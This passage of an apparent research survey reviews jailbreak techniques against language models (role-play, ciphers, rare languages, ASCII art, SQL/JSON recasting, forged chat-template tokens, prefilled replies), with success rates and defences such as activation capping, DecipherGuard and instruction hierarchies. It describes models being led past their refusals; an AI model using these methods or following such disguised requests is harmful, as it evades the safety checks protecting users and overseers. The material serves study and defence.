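The researchers also had Qwen answer an innocent question in one of the 275 roles, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. The further the first answer had moved from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Leaving the default character seems to make harmful answers possible but not certain, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

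Models can also drift away from the assistant persona without an attacker. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to it when discussing coding or writing, but drifted when talking with emotionally distressed users or philosophizing about the nature of AI.

Lu and colleagues then tested a way to limit the movement, which they call activation capping. Let h be the model's internal state for a token at some layer, v the direction of the axis and τ a floor. At each token the software makes the change

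h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies towards the assistant end. Suppose that v has length one and the floor is 5. A state at 7 stays as it is, because the minimum is zero. A state at 2 is three short, so the software adds three units of v and brings it up to 5. The researchers set the floor at about the level of a typical assistant answer and applied it across 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

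This cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. That is a good result for a simple change, but a model that initially gave harmful answers 80% of the time would still do so about a third of the time. Lu and colleagues chose the settings by comparing many of them on these same tests, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are. None of the four tests measures writing or acting ability, which is most likely to suffer when a model cannot move far from its usual persona.

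### What refusing fiction would cost

Role-play has legitimate uses, such as writing a murderer for a novel or playing against a bandit in a text game. Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by meaning and found most of the jailbreaks close to ordinary prompts for games and stories, many of which also asked ChatGPT to play a character. A filter that blocked all prompts of this kind would block those ordinary users too. A model that learns to reject the role-play framing itself can also refuse harmless requests, as the early Claude model did with role-play templates and the GPT-3.5 version did when it would not add one and one.

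Models have trouble playing bad characters. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked leading models of 2025 to play 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model took off points for anything out of character. The average score was 3.21 for paragons such as Jean Valjean, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. Most of the drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists. The models had particular difficulty with deceit and manipulation, and often played schemers as merely aggressive.

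Yi and colleagues attribute models' weaker portrayals of villains to safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness. That is plausible, but the study did not compare the same model with and without safety training, and villains may just be harder to play. Villains made up only 2.6% of the characters in the larger collection from which the test came, so models may also have seen fewer of them.

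Qwen3-Max doesn't fit the explanation well. It had the largest drop between flawed and selfish characters that Yi and colleagues report (0.65 points), yet it was also among the models most vulnerable to the stories of Bisconti and colleagues, at 94%. A model can apparently play villains poorly and still be easy to jailbreak with fiction, so making models worse at fiction may not make them safer.

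### Judging the answer instead of the frame

One defence against role-play attacks is to let the model play the character and check what it writes. Suppose a book club's model must not reveal a novel's ending, and a user asks it to play a librarian. The model can safely describe her desk, her tea and her opinion of the author, but giving away the ending breaks the club's rule even in character. OpenAI followed the same reasoning when it trained GPT-5 on the safety of its output, and Yi and colleagues call for training that takes the context into account.

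Judging a response without considering its fictional frame works best when the harm lies in information, because instructions remain usable when a character recites them. It works less well for hateful or manipulative speech. A novelist may need a bigot's monologue that someone else would want to post online, so the judge has to consider the frame in such cases.

How well output checking works also depends on the checker. Shen and colleagues added OpenAI's moderation tool of the time to GPT-3.5, which lowered the jailbreaks' average success rate by only 9.1 percentage points, though it lowered the most effective prompt's rate by 43.1 points. Two other tools, which checked the questions as well as the answers, lowered the average by 3 points or less. Luo and Han tested 15 more recent defences that screen the input, change it or screen the output. They found no single best defence, but some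 combinations blocked many attacks and did little damage to ordinary answers.

Even a strong model has difficulty recognising jailbreak attempts. Giarrusso and colleagues showed GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks of all kinds, and it identified 65.9% of them as attempts. This rose to 78.0% when it could consult their list of jailbreak techniques. Every conversation in the test was a real attack, so the experiment could not measure how often GPT-5 would mistake a novelist's request for an attack.

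*Split Personality Training* (2026) uses role-play as a defence by training a second, honest persona into the model to review what the main persona has written. In 30 attempts to jailbreak the main persona, using DAN and a newer technique among others, the reviewer never approved a harmful answer. But when attacks addressed the reviewer directly, an automated tool needed only about four attempts on average to fool it. A small addition to the text that activates the reviewer protected it in one of the two models.

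## Encodings, ciphers, rare languages and code formats

An encoding attack changes the notation of the forbidden question, unlike a role-play attack, which leaves the question readable and changes the scene around it. An encoding attack works only if the model can decode the request and the refusals it learned in safety training do not extend to the encoded version.

### Between too easy and too hard

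An encoded request gets past a model's refusals only if the model can read the encoding but has not been trained to refuse requests written in it. Suppose a book club's assistant is meant to keep a novel's ending secret, and a member asks for the ending in code. If the code is too hard, the assistant replies with nonsense or answers a different question. If she only swaps a few letters for similar-looking digits, the assistant reads the question almost as easily as plain English and declines as usual.

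The chance of success is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(model decodes the request) × P(model answers, given that it decodes it).

In a made-up example, the assistant decodes the altered spelling 98% of the time but answers only 3% of the questions it decodes, so the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. It decodes a very hard cipher 4% of the time, so the success rate could not exceed 4% even if the assistant never declined. It decodes an easier cipher 70% of the time and answers 60% of the questions it decodes, so the success rate is 42%.

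Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, taught models a random substitution cipher within the conversation and then asked harmful questions in it. They could adjust the cipher's difficulty by changing how many letters it replaced. On Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose as the cipher got harder, then fell to zero. The models mostly refused when the cipher was easiest and mostly produced gibberish when it was hardest.

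Mismatched generalization would explain why models refuse requests in easy ciphers, but Huang and colleagues prefer another explanation, computational overload. A model that converses in cipher has to translate, work out an answer and judge whether the request is safe, all with a limited amount of computation. If translation uses too much of it, the safety judgement suffers. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because harder ciphers are also less like the text used in safety training. If overload is the cause, a model with more time to think should refuse more reliably, but the evidence on this is limited.

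### Simple ciphers and altered spelling

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic study of ciphers, *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*. In their method, CipherChat, they told the model it was an expert in a cipher, explained the cipher, and gave three enciphered examples of harmful questions with harmful answers. They then asked a new question in the same cipher and decoded the reply with a simple program. They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 kinds of unsafe question, with 199 questions of each kind in both English and Chinese.

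The table gives results for English questions about crime. A reply counts as usable if human readers, checking a sample of 50, found it natural and relevant.

| Notation | Usable replies, GPT-3.5 | Usable replies, GPT-4 | Unsafe replies, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English, same harmful examples | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Reversed alphabet | 0% | 24% | Not reported |
| Morse code | 0% | 86% | 55.3% |
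| Shifted alphabet (Caesar cipher) | 0% | 94% | 73.4% |
| Numeric character codes (ASCII) | 48% | 100% | 68.3% |

Morse code and the Caesar cipher failed against GPT-3.5 only because the model could not use them. GPT-4 could use both and answered prompts written in them. Across all 11 question types, the character codes produced unsafe replies 23.7% of the time from GPT-3.5 and 72.1% from GPT-4.

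The cipher was only part of why these attacks worked. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the three harmful examples with harmless ones, GPT-4's rate of unsafe replies fell from 73.4% to 25.6% for the Caesar cipher and from 68.3% to 2.0% for the character codes. Another version told GPT-4 that the conversation was in code but left everything in plain English. Its rate was 70.9%, about the same as with the real ciphers. Yuan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 has a "secret cipher" of its own. A simpler reading is that the instructions and examples framed the conversation as one where the usual rules did not apply, which makes this version closer to role-play than to encoding.

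*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses altered spelling, such as writing digits for letters, as its example of an easy cipher. Huang and colleagues also tried it, as one of 11 older encodings that included Base64 and Morse code. None of the 11 worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for any of 50 harmful requests, although 20.9% of a broader set of 320 requests succeeded with at least one of them.

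### How the dangerous region moves

As models improve, they can read harder notations, so attackers can use harder encodings. Yuan and colleagues tried GPT-4 on randomly scrambled alphabets, and it could not use them even after more than ten examples. They concluded that a model could use a letter cipher only if it had seen that cipher in pretraining. A year later, Huang and colleagues taught newer models random alphabets with ten examples of translation. With up to 20 attempts per request, they reached an ASR of 86.3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the broader set. This shows that the model could learn the ciphers, but the older encodings reached their 20.9% with only one attempt each, so the comparison overstates the new method's advantage.

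In the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, the stronger model had the higher peak success rate. On the Gemini models, however, success kept rising as the ciphers got easier, with no turning point. The attack in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* worked only on newer models, a more recent sign that the limit on how difficult a usable cipher can be is rising.

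Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested the decoding condition separately on recent models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to multiple-choice science questions and measured accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not, and decoding success correlated closely with accuracy (0.79). Opus 4.6 lost little accuracy under the jailbreaks when it could think for as long as it needed. These results show that a strong model of 2026 can usually read and use a complicated notation, but not how often it would answer a harmful request written in one, because the test measured accuracy on exam questions.

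An encoding can also stop working, since developers extend safety training to encodings once they know about them. Base64 worked on 34% of Wei and colleagues' requests to GPT-4. Later in 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach tried it on the June version with a different set of 520 requests, and it worked on 0.19% (*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, 2023). They suspect that OpenAI had added protection against it. GPT-4 could presumably still read Base64, so the attack probably failed because safety training now covered it.

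### Rare languages

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training. Yong and colleagues translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the replies back. They added no role, story or special instructions. They labelled each reply by hand as complying, refusing or unclear.

| Notation | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
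|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

Attacks in Hmong succeeded less often than attacks in Zulu (first column), but GPT-4 refused less often in Hmong than in any other language tested. Most of the Hmong attacks failed because the replies were too unclear to be useful. Excluding unclear replies, GPT-4 complied with 86% of the requests in Hmong and 76% in Zulu. A model with the same safety training but better Hmong would probably have been more dangerous in that language.

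An attacker who could try all four low-resource languages would have succeeded on 79% of requests. This is the best-known of these figures, but it allows four attempts per request, and no single language came close to it. The replies were less detailed than those to a popular English role-play prompt. In some, GPT-4 misunderstood the request, for example by taking "script" in a request about hacking to mean a play.

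Simply translating harmful requests has since become much less effective. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. With single translated messages, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, and its highest rate was 17.4%, in isiZulu. They cite a 2023 result of 83.5% for Kiswahili on GPT-3.5. The new percentages are rough because they kept only 47 requests that machine translation handled well, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

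Longer conversations succeeded far more often, including in English. When Marx and Dunaiski had native speakers correct the translations and carry on the conversations themselves, the average success rate rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. Poor translation had probably lowered the success rate, as they conclude, but the English rate also rose by 15 points, which translation cannot explain. Much of the gain may have come from the speakers adapting to the model's replies, which the automated script could not do.

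Safety is still consistently weaker in languages with less data, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Its evidence includes a 2026 study of 12 Indian languages.

What goes wrong inside the model is less obvious than it seems. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, compared three small open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the languages with the most data and 43.9% in those with the least. To see whether they had recognised the harm, the researchers computed a harmfulness score for each request,

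s(x) = h(x) · v,

where h(x) is the model's internal state at the end of the request x, and v is the direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one in ten well-resourced languages.

Harmful requests in the rare languages still scored higher than harmless ones, and the score usually separated the two well (most AUROCs were above 0.85). But harmful requests scored lower overall than in English. Suppose a model refuses when the score passes 5. A harmful request might score 8 in English and 4 in Sinhala, while a harmless one scores 1 in English and −1 in Sinhala. The two Sinhala scores are still clearly different, but neither is high enough to trigger a refusal. When the researchers added more of the direction v to the model's internal state, refusals in the rare languages often returned.

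So the models often detected the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. This agrees with what Ifebi and colleagues found in all but the rarest languages. In Yoruba, Ifebi and colleagues' classifier did little better than chance, but Aziz and colleagues still found a usable signal. The difference may come partly from how they measured it, because a general fall in scores can ruin the accuracy of a classifier with a fixed threshold but does not affect the AUROC.

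### Text drawn as pictures

An attacker can draw part of a request as large letters made of keyboard characters and write the rest as ordinary text. *ArtPrompt* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) first tested whether models could read such drawings. GPT-4 did best of the five model families tested, but it identified only 25% of single letters and digits, and got 3% of sequences of two to four characters completely right.

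The attack nevertheless reached an average ASR of 52% over 50 harmful requests, compared with 1% for the plain requests. The rate was 78% for GPT-3.5, 52% for Claude 2 and 32% for GPT-4. These figures are for an attacker who can use several styles of lettering. With only one style, the average was 36%. A reply counted as a success only if GPT-4, acting as the judge, gave it the highest of five grades for harm.

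The attack can work even though the models could hardly read the drawings. Jiang and colleagues explain that a model can often infer the missing word from the rest of the sentence. If a book-club member asks what happens to the heroine in the last ____ of the novel, the assistant hardly needs to read the word "chapter". The decoding condition still holds, since the model must decode the request as a whole and can use context to do so.

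Jiang and colleagues argue that safety training fails here because it covers only the meaning of words, not their shapes. They trained GPT-3.5 to read the drawings, raising its accuracy from 10% to 72%, and then repeated the attack. The share of replies with the highest harm grade fell only from 72% to 64%, or by four requests out of 50, so learning to read a notation is apparently not enough to make a model refuse harmful requests written in it.

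### Requests recast as code or data

A user can also rewrite a request as a table to complete, a data record or program code. For example, a book-club member might create a record with fields for a novel's title, its heroine and her fate, and ask the assistant to fill in the blanks. The words stay readable, but the task looks like clerical work. *StructuralSleight* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 such formats, from family-tree-like diagrams to web tables. Combined with other disguises, the formats reached an ASR of 94.62% on GPT-4o and 82.31% on Claude 3 Opus.

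Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues (2025) proposed a theory of this type of attack in *StructTransform*. They distinguished content transformations, which change a request's surface but leave it in natural language, from structure transformations, which move it into a formal syntax with its own grammar and logic. They classed translation, character encodings and role-play as content transformations, and writing the request as a database query as a structure transformation. They expected safety training to carry over much better to new content transformations than to new structures.

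The test used another model, DeepSeek V3, to rewrite 159 harmful requests in JSON, a common format for data records, and in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each request was tried up to ten times and counted as a success if any attempt worked. The combined attack added role-play and a character encoding.

| Model | Plain request | JSON | SQL | JSON combined | SQL combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
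| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6% | 17.0% | 88.7% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 62.3% | 96.2% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 7.5% | 78.6% | 76.7% | 94.3% | 86.2% |

The most useful result is that Claude refused 81% of the JSON prompts and 8% of the SQL ones, although it could surely read both formats. Yoosuf and colleagues point out that JSON already appeared in public collections of jailbreaks, so safety training had probably covered it, and that training did not carry over to SQL. Results for other formats varied just as widely. On Claude, a query language for graph databases reached 82.4%, while XML, an older format for documents and data, reached 14.5%.

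Their broader distinction has weaker support. On Llama 3.2 90B, the character encoding alone succeeded on 5.4% of requests, but the model refused only 8.6% of those prompts. It mostly decoded the text without answering, which had little to do with safety, so the low success rate is weak evidence that safety training carries over to a content transformation.

They also conclude that more capable models are more exposed, but this holds only for notations that smaller models cannot manage, such as complicated combinations. Attacks with the character encoding never worked on models built on the small Llama 3 8B, but most of these models became vulnerable when an easier encoding replaced it. With JSON or SQL alone, attacks succeeded slightly more often on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 than on the 90-billion-parameter version.

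OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, gave harmful answers to 46.5% of the requests after the first kind of attack and to 78% after four kinds. Claude and the larger Llama reached 100%, but only after eight kinds. The lower rate for o1 fits the overload account a little, since o1 had more time to reason, but OpenAI had also trained it to recall its safety rules while reasoning, which could also explain the result.

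### Decoding before screening

A safety classifier that reads only English can miss a request in cipher, so an obvious remedy is to decode the text first. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, built such a system with the toll-road company Transurban, whose customer-service chatbot has to keep customers' data in-house. The system looks for text in Base64, Zulu or a Caesar cipher, translates it into plain English, and passes the result to LlamaGuard, an open safety classifier. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned LlamaGuard on jailbreak examples by adding new parameters, about 0.06% of the total.

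One study applied ten jailbreaks to 1,879 unsafe requests. LlamaGuard alone blocked 81.6% of the plain requests but only 57.5% of the jailbreak versions. DecipherGuard blocked 94.05% of the jailbreak versions, and the gains were largest for the encodings.

| Attack | LlamaGuard blocks | DecipherGuard blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |

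Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, however. The system blocked 76.2% of the attacks with decoding alone and 92.3% with fine-tuning alone. Adding the decoder to the fine-tuned classifier gained less than two percentage points. But the fine-tuning examples came from the same ten attacks as the test, and often from the same underlying requests. Yang and colleagues did not test attacks that were missing from the training data, so it is unknown how well either part would handle a new encoding.

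The cost to ordinary users looks small at first. Of 2,000 harmless requests, DecipherGuard wrongly blocked 1.12%, compared with 0.13% for LlamaGuard. Yang and colleagues combine this false alarm rate (FAR) with the share of attacks blocked, the defence success rate (DSR), in a single score:

√(DSR × (1 − FAR)) = √(0.9405 × 0.9888) ≈ 0.964.

LlamaGuard scores 0.759. False alarms at this level hardly affect the score, but a customer-service desk would notice them. Out of 100,000 harmless messages, DecipherGuard would block about 1,120 and LlamaGuard about 130.

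Even that may be too low, because all the harmless requests were in plain English. If a customer asked about a toll bill in Zulu, the system would machine-translate her message before checking it, and nobody has measured how often such messages get blocked or how much delay the decoder adds. The prototype also sends Zulu text to an outside translation service, which the company wanted to avoid. Yang and colleagues recommend a locally hosted translator instead.

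### Training more widely and checking the answer

Safety training on encoded requests directly addresses the second condition, and the decline of Base64 attacks suggests that it can work for a known encoding. But if training on JSON does little to stop attacks written in SQL, developers may have to train on each notation separately, and Yoosuf and colleagues showed that a model can invent new ones on request.

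For rare languages, there may be a fix that needs no retraining. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language to set the threshold on the harmfulness score. Their software then strengthened the harm signal for requests above the threshold and removed it for those below. The models had refused harmful requests in these languages about 34 percentage points more often than harmless ones, and the change widened that gap to 54.5 points. The method does need access to the model's internals, and some harmful requests still got through.

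A checker that reads the model's answer doesn't need to decode the request if the answer is in plain text. If the answer is in cipher too, the checker has to understand the cipher as well as the model does. Huang and colleagues tested this by having a model check both the request and the reply in conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model, stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also flagged 96% of harmless requests in cipher, so it was mostly reacting to the cipher itself. When Sonnet checked its own conversations, it flagged no harmless requests but lowered the attack's success rate by only 10 percentage points, and the checks tripled the number of calls to the model.

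Blocking every cipher would be reasonable for a book club's chatbot but would suit a programming assistant badly, because its users work with Base64 and SQL every day. Blocking rare languages would shut out many of the roughly 1.2 billion people who, by Yong and colleagues' count, speak one.

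## Special tokens and forged conversation structure

An encoding attack changes how a request is written. A special-token attack leaves the words readable and changes who seems to have written them.

The model reads the whole conversation as one sequence, so a book-club member who imitates the chat template's markers might make part of her message look like a note from the organiser lifting the rule about endings. She might also make it look like the start of the assistant's own answer, which the model would then only have to finish.

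### The comparison with software injection

SQL injection is a similar, older attack on ordinary software. A website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's text into it, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) draw this comparison in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They also compare language models with operating systems, which give ordinary programs fewer privileges than the system's core, and argue that language models treat every instruction as if it came from the core.

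The comparison holds for the special tokens themselves, because a service can keep a user's text from becoming real special tokens, much as a website can keep a visitor's text out of a database command. But a database also has a fixed grammar, so once the text is in its slot, nothing the visitor writes can change how the database treats it. A model learned what special tokens mean from examples in which they always appeared with other clues to who was speaking, such as users asking questions and system messages laying down rules. The model can use those clues as well as the tokens to identify the speaker.

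### How models infer who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured which kind of clue has more influence. They placed passages of ordinary web text between the marks for each of five roles in turn: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its reply, and the output of a tool such as a web browser. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal states. Since the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marks.

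Ye and colleagues tested the classifier on a conversation about gardening. It gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning when the role markers were correct, 83% when there were no markers, and 85% when the markers assigned the whole conversation to the user. In a larger test on four open models, text written by users still received a 76 to 88% probability of being user text when the markers labelled it as tool output. The researchers call this mismatch role confusion.

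They also built an attack that imitates the style of a model's reasoning inside a user's message, and tested it on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time, while the attack succeeded 17 to 52% of the time on the GPT-5 models and over 80% on the other three. Absurd arguments did almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the attack apparently did not depend on the quality of the argument. Making the same argument in a different style cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%. Success also rose with the classifier's measure of confusion, from 9% in the group of attempts with the lowest scores to 90% in the group with the highest.

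This is good evidence that style affects which role a model assigns to text. Ye and colleagues go further and claim that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model, which is harder to show. Their classifier has to divide each token among five roles, so it can show that style and marks push the internal state in the same direction, but it can't rule out that the model keeps a separate record of the marks elsewhere. They also probed only open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

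Plain statements about who was speaking had a similar effect to imitated style. This complicates Damianakis and Psounis's distinction between claiming authority in prose and claiming it with forged marks, because a model may process the two in much the same way even though they look different on the page.

### ChatBug

*ChatBug* (2024) is an early study of this family of attacks, which general comparisons of jailbreaks rarely include. Jiang, Xu and colleagues, whose group had previously hidden words in ASCII art, point out that developers train a model to follow the chat template exactly, but users don't have to. They tested two departures from the template. In a format mismatch, the attacker alters or omits the template's markers. In a message overflow, the attacker's text extends into the space reserved for the assistant and supplies the beginning of a compliant answer.

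They sent 520 harmful requests to eight models. The table gives the share of replies that a safety classifier judged harmful. For the last column, an uncensored model wrote five openings for each request. A dash means the service's interface did not allow the attack.

| Model | Plain request | Marks omitted | Fixed opening | Openings by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.7% | 40.4% | 89.4% | 95.2% |
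| Mistral | 22.9% | 55.6% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 12.7% | 36.4% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 84.2% | 94.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | – | 83.5% | 91.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | – | 8.5% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | – | 24.2% | 48.1% |

Jiang and colleagues also counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, which sometimes gives much higher figures. With the marks omitted, 90.6% of Vicuna's replies counted as successes by this measure, but the classifier labelled only 40.4% harmful. Perhaps a model without its marks partly reverts to continuing text, as a base model does, so many of its replies are neither refusals nor answers.

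Swapping in another model's template succeeded much less often than omitting the marks. It worked at most 1.5% of the time on Llama 3, and less often than the plain request on Mistral. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training carries over from one template to another, although swapping still reached a 37.9% success rate on Vicuna.

To defend against both attacks, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna on examples of them. After 20 passes through the data, the fixed opening succeeded on 1.9% of the test requests. But Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model converses and follows instructions, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. They compare this to dropping from about the level of the largest Llama 2 chat model to below the smallest. After five passes, the score had fallen only half as much, but the fixed opening still worked 23.1% of the time. Two other defences, a safety reminder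 in the system message and a safer way of picking tokens, also lowered the score and barely protected against the fixed opening, which succeeded 63.3% of the time with the first and 90.0% with the second.

The trade-off is real for this small model and this training recipe, but no other model was tested, and the test used the same kinds of attack as the training.

### Why the first words matter so much

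Supplying the start of a model's reply is known as pre-filling. It works because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens, which Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment. They write the probability of a harmful answer h to a request x as a product,

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁),

where h₁ is the answer's first token. Training can make the product tiny by lowering the first factor alone. Suppose the book club's assistant starts to give away the ending once in 1,000 attempts, and finishes 90% of the answers it starts that way. It then spoils the novel 0.09% of the time. A member who can write the opening herself sets the first factor to 1, and the rate becomes 90%.

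Supplying five tokens of a harmful answer to the chat version of Llama-2-7B succeeded for 42.1% of requests, and supplying 40 tokens raised the success rate to 57.0%.

Qi and colleagues then trained the model on 256 examples of answers that begin harmfully before switching to a refusal. They left out the harmful part half the time, and otherwise it ran for up to 100 tokens. To keep the model useful, they also included ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers. The two rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, while the model's win rate against an older model's answers fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. This seems to be a smaller loss of helpfulness than the ChatBug remedy caused, though the two groups measured helpfulness differently. The training also cut the success rate of computer-optimised strings on one set of requests from 65.6% to 19.0%, which makes sense if both attacks depend on getting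 the model past the opening of its answer.

Newer methods extend the same idea. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training that suppressed unsafe tokens between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. The training also improved resistance to pre-filling. *Any-Depth Alignment* uses the template's own tokens as part of the defence. When the researchers inserted the tokens that open an assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, the model's internal state at that point indicated the harm far more clearly than its state at the latest word of the answer. The signal grew stronger as the answer got longer.

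### Who is exposed in 2026

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one with public parameters) also controls its template and can write the start of any reply. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 23 pre-filling strategies on 50 such models, mainly with 179 requests about weapons capable of mass casualties and similar dangers. An answer counted as a success only if two judge models both found it harmful. On most of the large recent models, the best single strategy succeeded on between 74% and more than 90% of requests, and all the strategies combined succeeded on close to 100%. Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model, was the most resistant, but the combined strategies still succeeded on 75% of requests. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

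These figures assume a persistent attacker. Each strategy had five versions, any of which could succeed, so the combined figure allows 115 attempts per request. Some models were also weak without pre-filling. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once in 115 plain attempts. Someone who has a model's parameters can also remove its refusals in other ways. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful output rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. Pre-filling is easier than retraining, but it adds little to what such a person can already do.

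Attackers using an ordinary chat window are in a much weaker position, because they supply only the text of a message and the service adds the special tokens. The service can also treat imitation tokens as plain text. Role confusion may still help these attackers, since it doesn't require genuine special tokens.

Developers who build on a hosted model have more control. They send the whole conversation through a programming interface, and some interfaces have let them write the beginning of the model's reply. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* used to recommend this for controlling the reply's data format and for keeping Claude in character during role-play. Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature from its newer models. According to its *Release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 launched without it in February, and Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have rejected such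 requests since their release in June. The entries give no reason. An OpenAI engineer did explain why OpenAI would not offer the feature, writing that "it gets around some of our policy/safety training".

That remark appears in TrendAI's *Sockpuppeting*, a security company's survey of which services accept a pre-filled reply.

| Service or software | Pre-filled reply |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own interface | Rejected |
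| Anthropic's own interface | Rejected from Claude 4.6; accepted on earlier models |
| Amazon Bedrock | Rejected |
| Google Vertex AI | Depends on the model |
| Microsoft Azure, reached through a proxy | Accepted |
| Common software for running one's own model | Accepted by default |

The same company may therefore block pre-filling on its own interface while another host accepts it for the same model. GPT-4o is an example.

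TrendAI made 420 attempts on each of ten models, seven of which accepted the pre-filled text. Success on those seven ranged from 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates are far below those of Struppek and colleagues, partly because TrendAI counted single attempts instead of the best of many. It is unclear how much of the success came from pre-filling, because TrendAI gives no rate for the same prompts without it, and the most successful versions also included a persona and an invented earlier reply in which the model had agreed to help.

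An interface that rejects pre-filled replies can still accept an invented history, because developers normally send the model's earlier replies back with each request. Anthropic has begun to restrict changes to that history. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that Anthropic's interface checks whether anything before a stored block of the model's reasoning has changed, and that requests from newer accounts normally fail if it has. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the restriction applies to all accounts, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. The stated purpose is to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output, so any protection against forged history is a side benefit. The check also works only if the history contains a stored block of reasoning.

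### Cleaning the input and separating the channels

The simplest defence is to remove or neutralise special tokens in text from outside. This barely affects ordinary users, who rarely have any reason to type them. But *MetaBreak* found that it is not a complete fix.

The software around the model must also label all text with the correct role, including web pages and other tool output. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats this as a security requirement, because training makes a model give more weight to text in a privileged role. If the software wrongly labels a web page with such a role, the training meant to protect the system message can make the model give more weight to the page.

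A more thorough approach would carry instructions and data in separate channels, as databases can. But a language model has to read both together to do its job, so researchers have looked for ways to keep the source of each token visible. Ye and colleagues describe some methods that repeat a source label throughout the text and others that build it into the numbers representing each token. Users can't type a label that is built into those numbers, so it is harder to forge than one in the text. The model still has to be trained to rely on the label when the style of the text suggests a different source.

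### Ranking the speakers

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions by source. In this instruction hierarchy, the system message outranks the user, and the user outranks text from websites and tools. The model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction that fits with the higher ones. For example, the assistant should answer in Spanish if a book-club member asks, but ignore her claim that the rule about endings no longer applies.

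"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training a model on examples where lower-level instructions are either compatible or in conflict with higher-level ones. In the compatible examples, a request is split into parts placed at different levels, and the model learns to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. In most of the conflicting examples, the model learns to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, this training improved resistance to system-message extraction by 63%.

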